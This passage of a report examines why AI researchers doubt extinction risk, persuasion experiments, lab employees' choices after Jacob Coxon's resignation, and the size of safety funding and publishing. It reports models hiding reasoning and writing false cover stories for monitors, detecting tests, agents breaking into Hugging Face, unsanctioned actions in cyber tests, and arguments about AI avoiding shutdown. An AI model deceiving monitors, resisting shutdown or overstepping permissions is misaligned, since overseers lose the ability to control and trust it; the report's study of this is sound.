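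The survey provides little evidence about financial motives because the industry group was tiny; its averages are consistent with 14 respondents. They agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27), but chance could easily produce that difference in a group this small. They agreed less than academics that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

Participants' beliefs did correlate with what they wanted. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the claim that people can always turn AI off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted anyone to build it rated it 1.8. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, but so would sound reasoning, since someone who believes AI can always be turned off has less reason to wait.

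### A few minutes of reading

An experiment can settle the direction of cause by assigning the reading at random. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, chosen randomly. Three were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading.

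Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Field takes this as a sign that the two views of AI are hard to shift. The small sample could also explain the result, because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. An experiment of that size could have detected only a large effect, which few people would expect from five minutes of reading.

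Some participants explained what had put them off. One complained that the text "extrapolate[d] naively" from a graph, and said that doing the same with Moore's law would predict transistors too small to be physically possible. This reader had understood the argument and raised an objection that a longer version might have answered.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a larger, rougher test on the American public. About 570 people in four polls estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated it again. In the main poll, 65% did not change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3%.

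In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimate while only 7 raised it. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. People in the first poll read the counterarguments last, with no replies to them, so the order may have mattered as much as the content. The result therefore doesn't establish that the public finds the sceptics more convincing.

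One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. The researchers introduced it as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it only claimed that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling. It ranked third from last at raising their estimates of the risk, and an appeal to expert opinion ranked last. A commenter suggested that the appeal reassured many participants, because it gave 5% as an example of what experts believe and the median participant had started at 11%.

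Short messages can still affect how people feel. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it. The two results are compatible because a headline may remind people of a danger they already half believe in, whereas a paragraph of reasoning has to give them a new belief.

### An hour of conversation

Unlike a text, an interviewer can respond to a person's objections. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. This makes the sample more representative than most in this area, although people could still refuse to take part.

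Gates put two arguments to researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. For each argument, 55 researchers, or about 60% of those who gave an answer, called it valid at some point in the conversation. Thirty of those who accepted the first argument had never heard of AI alignment. Apparently, the main reason they had not already agreed with the argument was that they had not met it before.

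Those who disagreed usually said that developers would not design a system's objective that way, or that people or other AI systems would oversee it and catch the problem. Some expected testing to reveal the faults. Gates also met many researchers who assumed that governments, leading companies or society in general were already dealing with the issue.

Five or six months later, Gates wrote to most of the researchers again, and nearly all replied. About half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a far larger effect than anyone has achieved with a page of text. But Gates had no comparison group, the researchers were reporting to the person who had tried to interest them, and a "lasting effect" could include becoming more confident that the worry is misplaced. The effect on their plans was modest. Of the 55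 who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of them wanted to learn more first or needed a specific research question or some incentive.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, compares the anonymous answers that 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

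People estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad by choosing from wide bands such as 40–60%. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people stayed in the same band. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this overstates the change because a few people moving up one band could shift the median by 20 points.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
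|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

*Changes in estimated risk at the Harvard event. Familiarity is people's own description, and one person who had heard nothing before is left out.*

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, as we would expect if ignorance was holding them back. But before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates as people who barely knew them, and afterwards the newcomers gave higher estimates than the experienced people. If people grew steadily more worried as they learned more, the experienced people should have given higher estimates at the start. Perhaps an hour with a persuasive speaker moves newcomers further than reading both sides would. Or perhaps the newcomers who came to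 a talk with that title were already unusually worried.

Without a control group, nobody can say how people's answers would have changed after an hour on some other subject. Random changes should go down about as often as up, but 29 people raised their estimates and only 6 lowered them, so something about the evening almost certainly moved people. It is less clear that the arguments changed their minds, because people may also want to agree with a speaker they have just applauded, and nobody asked them again a month later. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the share who raised their estimate falls from 33% to 22%.

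The audience was self-selected, which is a bigger problem for generalizing the result. These people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. They might be easier to persuade than the public because they were sympathetic, or harder because their estimates had less room to rise. The study therefore shows that a live event can raise estimates among people willing to attend one, a group that excludes most of those who are reluctant to engage.

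### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were experts in AI or related fields. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. For eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

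The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% between the start and the end. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said that something other than the discussions had changed their forecasts. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the arguments is a poor explanation for these sceptics' views. Financial interest is also a poor explanation, because generalist forecasters have less reason than an AI engineer to hope that the risk is small.

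The institute had picked people because they disagreed strongly, so they were perhaps the least likely to change their minds. Experts also commonly hold on to their views when they argue. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked on joint studies with their opponents said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

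Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group expected AI to replace humanity as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

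The sceptics generally distrusted multi-step arguments but said that real demonstrations could change their minds. One of the most informative would be a finding by METR or a similar group that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Bengio and Carlini also changed their minds after seeing what new models could do. Repeating the argument to people like this, however clearly, is probably a waste of time.

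### Where the arguments diverge

If the two sides wanted different things, evidence would not bring them together. *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and since revised, examines where their reasoning diverges. Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and Özgecan Koçak used transcripts from April 2018 to March 2026 of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose guests have included many prominent people in AI.

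The researchers used language models to break each guest's case into a conclusion and its premises, label each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement, and fill in premises the speaker had left unstated. They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. For each pair that disagreed, they used the models to look for "root" disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

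Claims about causes made up 40% of the roots but 29% of the premises, and forecasts made up 26% of the roots but 11% of the premises. Present facts made up 19% of the roots and 39% of the premises. Value judgements made up only 11% of the roots. In the pairing of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether good AI systems could contain the damage from bad ones.

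Throughout the debate, optimists tended to see AI as something people design and can therefore control, while pessimists expected abilities and failures that no designer would foresee. Anthis and colleagues found a similar dispute in their interviews, over whether developers build AI from the top down or its abilities emerge from training at scale. Experiments and the results of forecasts can settle some of this disagreement, so there is more hope of resolving it than of resolving a clash of values.

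Podcast guests are more practised at arguing than most people, and nobody knows whether ordinary researchers disagree for the same reasons. Language models also made every judgement about what counted as a root, and a third model settled disagreements between the first two. The method can't detect self-interest. A guest who doubts the danger because he owns shares in an AI company will still talk about causes and forecasts, and may believe those are his reasons.

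### From agreement to action

Even a convincing argument may not lead anyone to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI to find out which ones would get them to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

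Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Those about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The theme mattered more than the style, so a message about jobs tended to do better than one about extinction whether it gave a plain warning or told a story.

Making people choose between messages is a good way to find the strongest one, because people who rate messages one by one often give them all high marks. But the resulting ranking doesn't show how many people any message persuades. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages still has to call one of them the least compelling each time, so extinction could come last and still persuade plenty of people. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a subject, and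 one odd message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health.

The researchers, who are campaigners, think extinction messages fail because people avoid thoughts of death and misjudge exponential growth. They recommend talking about jobs and children instead. A 2023 Rethink Priorities survey suggests another possible explanation. The most common reason people gave for rejecting the extinction statement was that other problems mattered more, and a message can convince someone with that view that the danger is real without giving her a reason to put it above her job.

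The test also took place almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation post, and the same messages might rank differently now. Extinction may seem less like science fiction, or people may have grown tired of hearing about it.

### How to separate ignorance from motive

These studies vary what people hear but not their motives, and a better experiment would vary both. Researchers could recruit engineers who own shares in AI companies and engineers of similar skill in other industries. Because people are poor judges of their own familiarity with the arguments, everyone would first take a short test, such as explaining why an AI assistant might disable its off switch.

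Half of each group, chosen at random, would then talk with someone who makes the case for the control problem and answers their objections. The other half would talk for just as long about AI and music. The experimenters would also tell some people, chosen at random, that the likely remedy is more public money for safety research, and others that it is a halt to AI development. The danger is the same in both versions, but a shareholder would have much more to lose by believing in it in the second.

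| Reason for doubt | Engineers outside AI | Shareholders, cheap remedy | Shareholders, costly remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Financial motive | +10 | +10 | +2 |
| Settled disagreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Made-up results: the average rise in people's estimate of the risk, in percentage points, compared with those who talked about music.*

The comparison between the last two columns matters more than whether anyone changes their mind, because people can give up even beliefs they have a motive to hold. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which conversations with an AI system, using evidence tailored to each person, substantially and durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had assumed that people hold such beliefs because they want to, and that evidence would not help. So a shareholder who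 changes her mind after a good conversation might still have had a motive for her earlier doubts. The similarity to conspiracy theories ends there, since sceptics about superintelligence may be right.

Zeros in every column could mean that the conversation was unconvincing, so they are evidence of settled disagreement only among people who did well on the first test. The researchers could ask these people in advance what evidence would persuade them, then return if it appears. Someone who accepts the evidence was probably waiting for it, while someone who immediately finds a new reason for doubt seems more likely to have a motive for doubting, though a single case would prove little.

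The experiment would have to be much larger than Field's. If individual changes typically vary by 20 percentage points around the average, the researchers would need about 500 shareholders in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the cheap and costly remedies. They should also contact everyone six months later, as Gates did, and begin with a question that does not mention AI, such as the Existential Risk Observatory's request to list the three events people think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. They could then ask whether the engineers had done anything about the risk. Many engineers would guess the purpose of the study and try to look open-minded, so their actions over those six months would be better evidence than the number they gave on the day.

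## What people in AI companies do once they accept the risk

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Two colleagues publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed. Opinion surveys are poor evidence of what people who hold this belief do about it.

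### A resignation and two replies

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he says he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried that it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

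He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he thinks preventing a global race may eventually require a temporary ban on improving models. Such a ban would probably reduce the value of the OpenAI shares he still owns, so financial self-interest is a poor explanation for his warning.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In the same post, he wrote that Anthropic is trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better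 behavior".

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually own more shares, so if he is right, having a larger stake does not make people disbelieve the risk. This is only one manager's impression, and some senior staff may have joined the industry because they were already worried.

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026), and the speaker of New York's city council asked him to testify about AI. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time current employees backed him. Their replies shocked some readers, including Newport in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, more than the resignation did. Wennerberg thought Hubinger had reported the possibility of extinction like "a fun little factoid". Wennerberg contrasted Hubinger with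 the protesters of Stop AI, whose sincerity nobody doubts and some of whom have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates.

Choosing alignment research over chaining yourself to a gate is hardly a sign of disbelief, since the research may do more good. Hubinger's job is to work on the problem, so he is not a clear case of inaction. Pretraining researchers are a clearer case, because their work makes models more capable.

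### Doubts about unreleased models

By November, some employees were also worried about models the companies had already trained. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside both companies. They said many employees no longer believe anyone can safely release the strongest models, which have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of these models hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are.

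Mills doesn't say how many employees hold each view, and people with serious doubts have more reason to talk to a reporter than people without any. But neither company's reply contradicted her account. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

One proposal is to keep the most capable models inside the companies. This would make it harder for criminals to misuse them, but it wouldn't stop the race to develop stronger models if each model helps to build its successor. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff already used heavily for coding and for generating data. Anthropic itself told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

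### Why they stay

Insiders who accept the risk most often say they stay because someone less careful would build the technology anyway. Coxon describes this as Anthropic's theory, and Marks mentions it alongside commercial pressure. People also stay because safety research needs the strongest models, because they hope to influence decisions from inside, or because they expect AI to do enormous good.

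Access matters most to people who study how models misbehave. Tomek Korbak, until recently a safety researcher at OpenAI, tried to find out why its Astra models had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. An outsider could not have done this work without the company's help. A pretraining engineer can't defend her job on the same grounds, because she doesn't study the danger.

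Staff do have some influence. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signing required little, since the statement doesn't ask anyone to stop now, but the endorsements put both companies on record as wanting a way to slow development.

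The history of OpenAI is less encouraging. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on aligning superintelligence, left in 2024 and said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that around half of the company's safety staff had left by that August. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also resigned, described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI and told Fortune (2024) that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish. In February 2026, OpenAI dismantled another team, which was meant to ensure that AGI benefits everyone (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*).

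People who left one company often joined or founded another. Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, went to Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started his own company. Coxon is unusual because he left the industry.

AI could bring very large benefits, but slower development would only delay them. Someone who stays at an AI company for those benefits therefore has to believe that the delay would do more harm than the extra safety would prevent.

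### The argument that someone else will build it

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if it stays in the race and a 12% chance if it leaves while its rivals continue. Leaving would add two percentage points, or 160 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people, so staying looks like the responsible choice. But if every company stopped, the chance might fall to 1%, which they might all prefer.

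| | Rivals keep building | Rivals stop |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps building | 10% | 4% |
| The company stops | 12% | 1% |

*Made-up chances of catastrophe, as one company might estimate them.*

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on no matter what the others do. That isn't true of a company that cares only about avoiding catastrophe. It will build while its rivals build, but it will stop if it can reliably check that they have stopped, because the risk of catastrophe is then 1% if it stops and 4% if it builds.

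Now suppose the company would accept five extra percentage points of risk for the profits and prestige of building superintelligence. Building after its rivals have stopped adds only three points, so it keeps building. If every company thinks like this, they are in a real prisoner's dilemma, and someone will have to force them to stop. You can't tell from a company's public statements which of these situations it is in, since in both it can honestly say that it would prefer a world where everyone stops.

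The 10% and 12% depend on further assumptions. Say the company has a one-in-three chance of reaching superintelligence first, with a 6% chance of catastrophe if it does and 12% if a rival does. The overall chance is then 2% + 8%, or 10%. But if competition from this company makes its rivals hurry, their 12% might become 15%. The overall chance would rise to 2% + 10%, or 12%, and the company would achieve nothing by taking part. The same would be true if it were no more careful than its rivals. Smaller errors in both estimates are enough to make taking part harmful. If the chance of catastrophe is 9% for the company and 14% for its rivals, the overall chance is 12.3%.

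Some evidence supports the view that rivals will take over work that a company gives up. Hours after the Pentagon stopped using Claude in a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). But that contract was for existing technology. A company that gave up building superintelligence would also withdraw its researchers and computers from the effort, and its rivals might not replace them for some time.

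Companies that each justify building AI by claiming to be more careful than their rivals can't all be right, and the evidence that Anthropic is more careful is mixed. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra over cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said it did not need to pause work on its own strongest models if it followed its safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests. Most of the activity came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), though such a count depends on how much each model was tested.

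The example also leaves out the effect a company could have on others by leaving publicly. If its departure had a chance *q* of making everyone else stop, the risk after leaving would be 12% × (1 − *q*) + 1% × *q*, which is below 10% when *q* is above about 18%. One engineer's resignation is very unlikely to have that much effect, but a leading company's departure might if it gave up its main business and published its reasons.

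Nobody can look up these numbers, and changing them by a few points can reverse the conclusion. An employee with valuable shares has a reason to guess that her company is careful, that its rivals are reckless and that a general halt is hopeless. Each guess may be reasonable, but motivated reasoning would favor all three. Coxon told Axios that there "sometimes" seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped to justify pushing ahead. People who think about their competitors every day might also overestimate them without any financial motive.

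The argument changes when an engineer applies it to her own job. If the company would replace her with someone equally good and careful, whether she stays or leaves would barely affect the risk. She can claim that she makes the company safer only if she believes her replacement would care less or object less.

### What discourages people from speaking up

An employee who speaks out can lose a lot of money. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Axios notes that other researchers who quit over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. They may have waited for financial reasons, though they may also have needed years to decide that their employer was on the wrong path.

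Confidentiality rules make it harder for employees to give outsiders evidence. An employee can say that AI might kill everyone without revealing any secrets, but usually can't describe how an unreleased model behaved in a test. Companies have good reasons for these rules, since the details might help competitors or criminals. In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked.

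Loyalty can also keep people quiet, and it can survive bad treatment. In October 2026, three more safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired wrote that the company had been "much more than a job for us". They said they had the utmost respect for their former colleagues and urged them to keep holding OpenAI to its mission.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The three were Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. News of their dismissal broke on 1 October, and OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information in violation of its policies. A week later they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny that they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders or that they gave *The Information*, a technology publication, the material for an article about models that are harder to monitor. They say the article damaged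 their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave different accounts of what had gone wrong. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported herself within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work.

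OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, and it gave no specific reasons.

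Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers have described their own conduct in some detail, but they have an obvious interest in making it look innocent. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without revealing more secrets or risking a lawsuit. It would help to know what the written rules were at the time. OpenAI's account would be more believable if it had fired people on other teams for similar breaches, while evidence that other employees had shared similar material with outsiders and kept their jobs would support the researchers.

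The dismissals could frighten other staff in either case. Wang warned that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with such groups. Even a justified firing can make other staff more cautious if the employer doesn't explain what is allowed.

Saying alarming things in public seems to be less dangerous for employees than sharing information about particular models. In November, Wennerberg still described Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment lead, two months after Hubinger had said publicly that the company had no plan, and 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". If the companies do tolerate opinions about extinction more easily than such disclosures, the public will hear many frightening estimates and get little of the evidence needed to check them.

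### Rationalisation or sound judgement

Stanciuc calls the situation a trap rather than hypocrisy, because nobody believes they can stop alone. This fairly describes what insiders say, but people can also like being in the trap. An engineer might stay for the money and the interesting work and still be right that leaving would make things worse.

The case for staying is strongest for people like Hubinger, who work on the danger directly and say openly how bad it is. For people who make models more capable, the case depends almost entirely on their company being more careful than its rivals and not pushing them to go faster. Those claims may be true, but the people who rely on them would have to give up a great deal if they were false.

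A company that builds only because its rivals do should become more willing to slow down when a rival does. OpenAI's decision in August was a small test of this, and Anthropic's answer that it needed no pause is slight evidence against the sincerity of companies that make this argument. But both companies paused some training while they investigated incidents with their models, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, so a rival that had relied on OpenAI's restraint would soon have regretted it. An agreement that every company could verify would be a much better test, because a company that looked for reasons to refuse it could no longer blame its rivals.

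For individuals, the most useful number is the gap between the 10% and the 12%, not the overall risk. Researchers could ask a company's employees how much safer its participation makes the world, then ask equally well-informed people at rival companies and at organisations that don't issue shares the same question about that company. If everyone agreed about the danger but each company's staff thought that only their own company reduced it, bias would be the likely explanation.

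Employees could also write down in advance what would make them leave or object publicly. Coxon says that models' ability to detect when they are being tested was once science fiction and is now "just a daily fact". Someone who five years ago would have called that a reason to stop, and now treats it as an ordinary part of the job, may have learned that it is less dangerous than it sounded, or may have relaxed her limit because the models had reached it. A written record wouldn't settle which, but she would have to explain the change. The employees who told Mills that nobody can safely release their strongest models could start by writing down what they will do if their company releases one.

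## Effects on research funding and on what gets studied

Few papers by AI researchers are about the control problem, which is what we would expect if most of them give it low priority. But the number varies greatly with what counts as safety research, and reluctance is only one possible reason that it is low.

### Safety's share of AI papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University uses a machine learning model to identify safety papers in a large database of research articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or 2% of all AI research. Safety output grew by 312% over those years, but the rest of the field grew too, and the share was the same 2% that Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* had reported from an earlier ETO study.

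ETO has since extended its data to 2024, according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, and the new figures imply a slightly higher share. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, which is 21% of the world total, so there are about 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation from ETO's figures for AI as a whole gives about 1.85 million articles, so safety's share is about 3%. Some of the rise may come from improvements to the database. By comparison, about 10% of AI articles concern medicine.

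Most of that 3% has little to do with superintelligence. ETO counts any research on making AI systems do their job in the real world with few harmful side effects, so papers on biased hiring software and on image recognition that fails in fog both qualify. ETO also leaves out some work on the control problem, because it usually excludes research agendas and most policy research. Critch's agenda on AI and human survival would probably not count.

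The leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, have accepted 55,794 papers since 2019. A language model sorted them by title and abstract, counting safety separately from fairness and general reliability. Safety papers made up 0.3% of those accepted in 2019, 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS. This definition of safety is stricter than ETO's but the recent share is higher, so safety seems to be more popular at these conferences than in the rest of the field.

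Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 457 are about training models to behave as intended. Only 34 concern models that scheme or deceive, and 9 concern ways to limit the damage a disobedient model could do. Those 43 papers make up less than 0.1% of all papers the conferences accepted. Adding the papers on training, oversight, monitoring and a few related topics raises the share to 1.3%. Both figures exclude the many safety results that researchers publish only as reports or blog posts.

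### How much money there is

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expects to pass $1 billion for the year.

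The sums are much smaller if they include only technical work on alignment and oversight. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on such projects at around $12 million, a fourteenth of the funder's own broader total. The rest went to activities such as training newcomers, which may lead to alignment research later.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a platform that raises money for such projects, estimates what each philanthropic funder gives.

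| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

*Manifund's estimates of philanthropic spending on AI safety, with totals added. Some money appears twice, because funders also give to one another.*

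Many of these figures are informed guesses. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is based partly on grants the foundation has not yet listed, and its programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own because Manifund added up the public lists of two funds.

Governments spend less. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for about 60 research projects. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, and other companies and philanthropists contributed, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. ARIA, a British research agency, has a separate £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. In the United States, NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) proposes raising the budget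 of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from $11 million to $28 million. The stated purpose is to speed up innovation and secure American dominance of the market, so the increase might not pay for much work on control.

Investment in AI is hundreds of times larger than philanthropic funding for AI safety. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the four companies spend as much in 20 hours as philanthropists expect to give to AI safety all year.

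Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that investment through deals involving privately held AI companies more than doubled in 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Stanford AI Index 2026* puts the total at $581.7 billion. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026) explains that this total excludes listed companies and what firms spend internally on research or data centres. Philanthropic spending on safety in 2025 was about 0.1% of the total.

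These ratios are poor evidence of reluctance. An airport spends far more on runways than on studying accidents, but that doesn't mean it is indifferent to crashes. Spending on data centres serves paying customers, while spending on safety research goes mostly to salaries and a modest amount of computing. The philanthropic totals also omit what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which may be a large part of the field. Comparing numbers of papers is fairer.

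### Where reluctance could reduce the work

Yampolskiy writes that misplaced scepticism harms the allocation of "sufficient resources" to safety, but he does not measure the harm. The harm could occur in several places, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Grant reviewers might reject proposals about superintelligence as unserious, but funds that specialise in safety have no trouble attracting applicants. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, of which reviewers shortlisted 101. Manifund reports that a smaller fund, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but the $1 million available paid for only 33. A fund for research on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, chose eight of more than 100 applicants in its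 first round.

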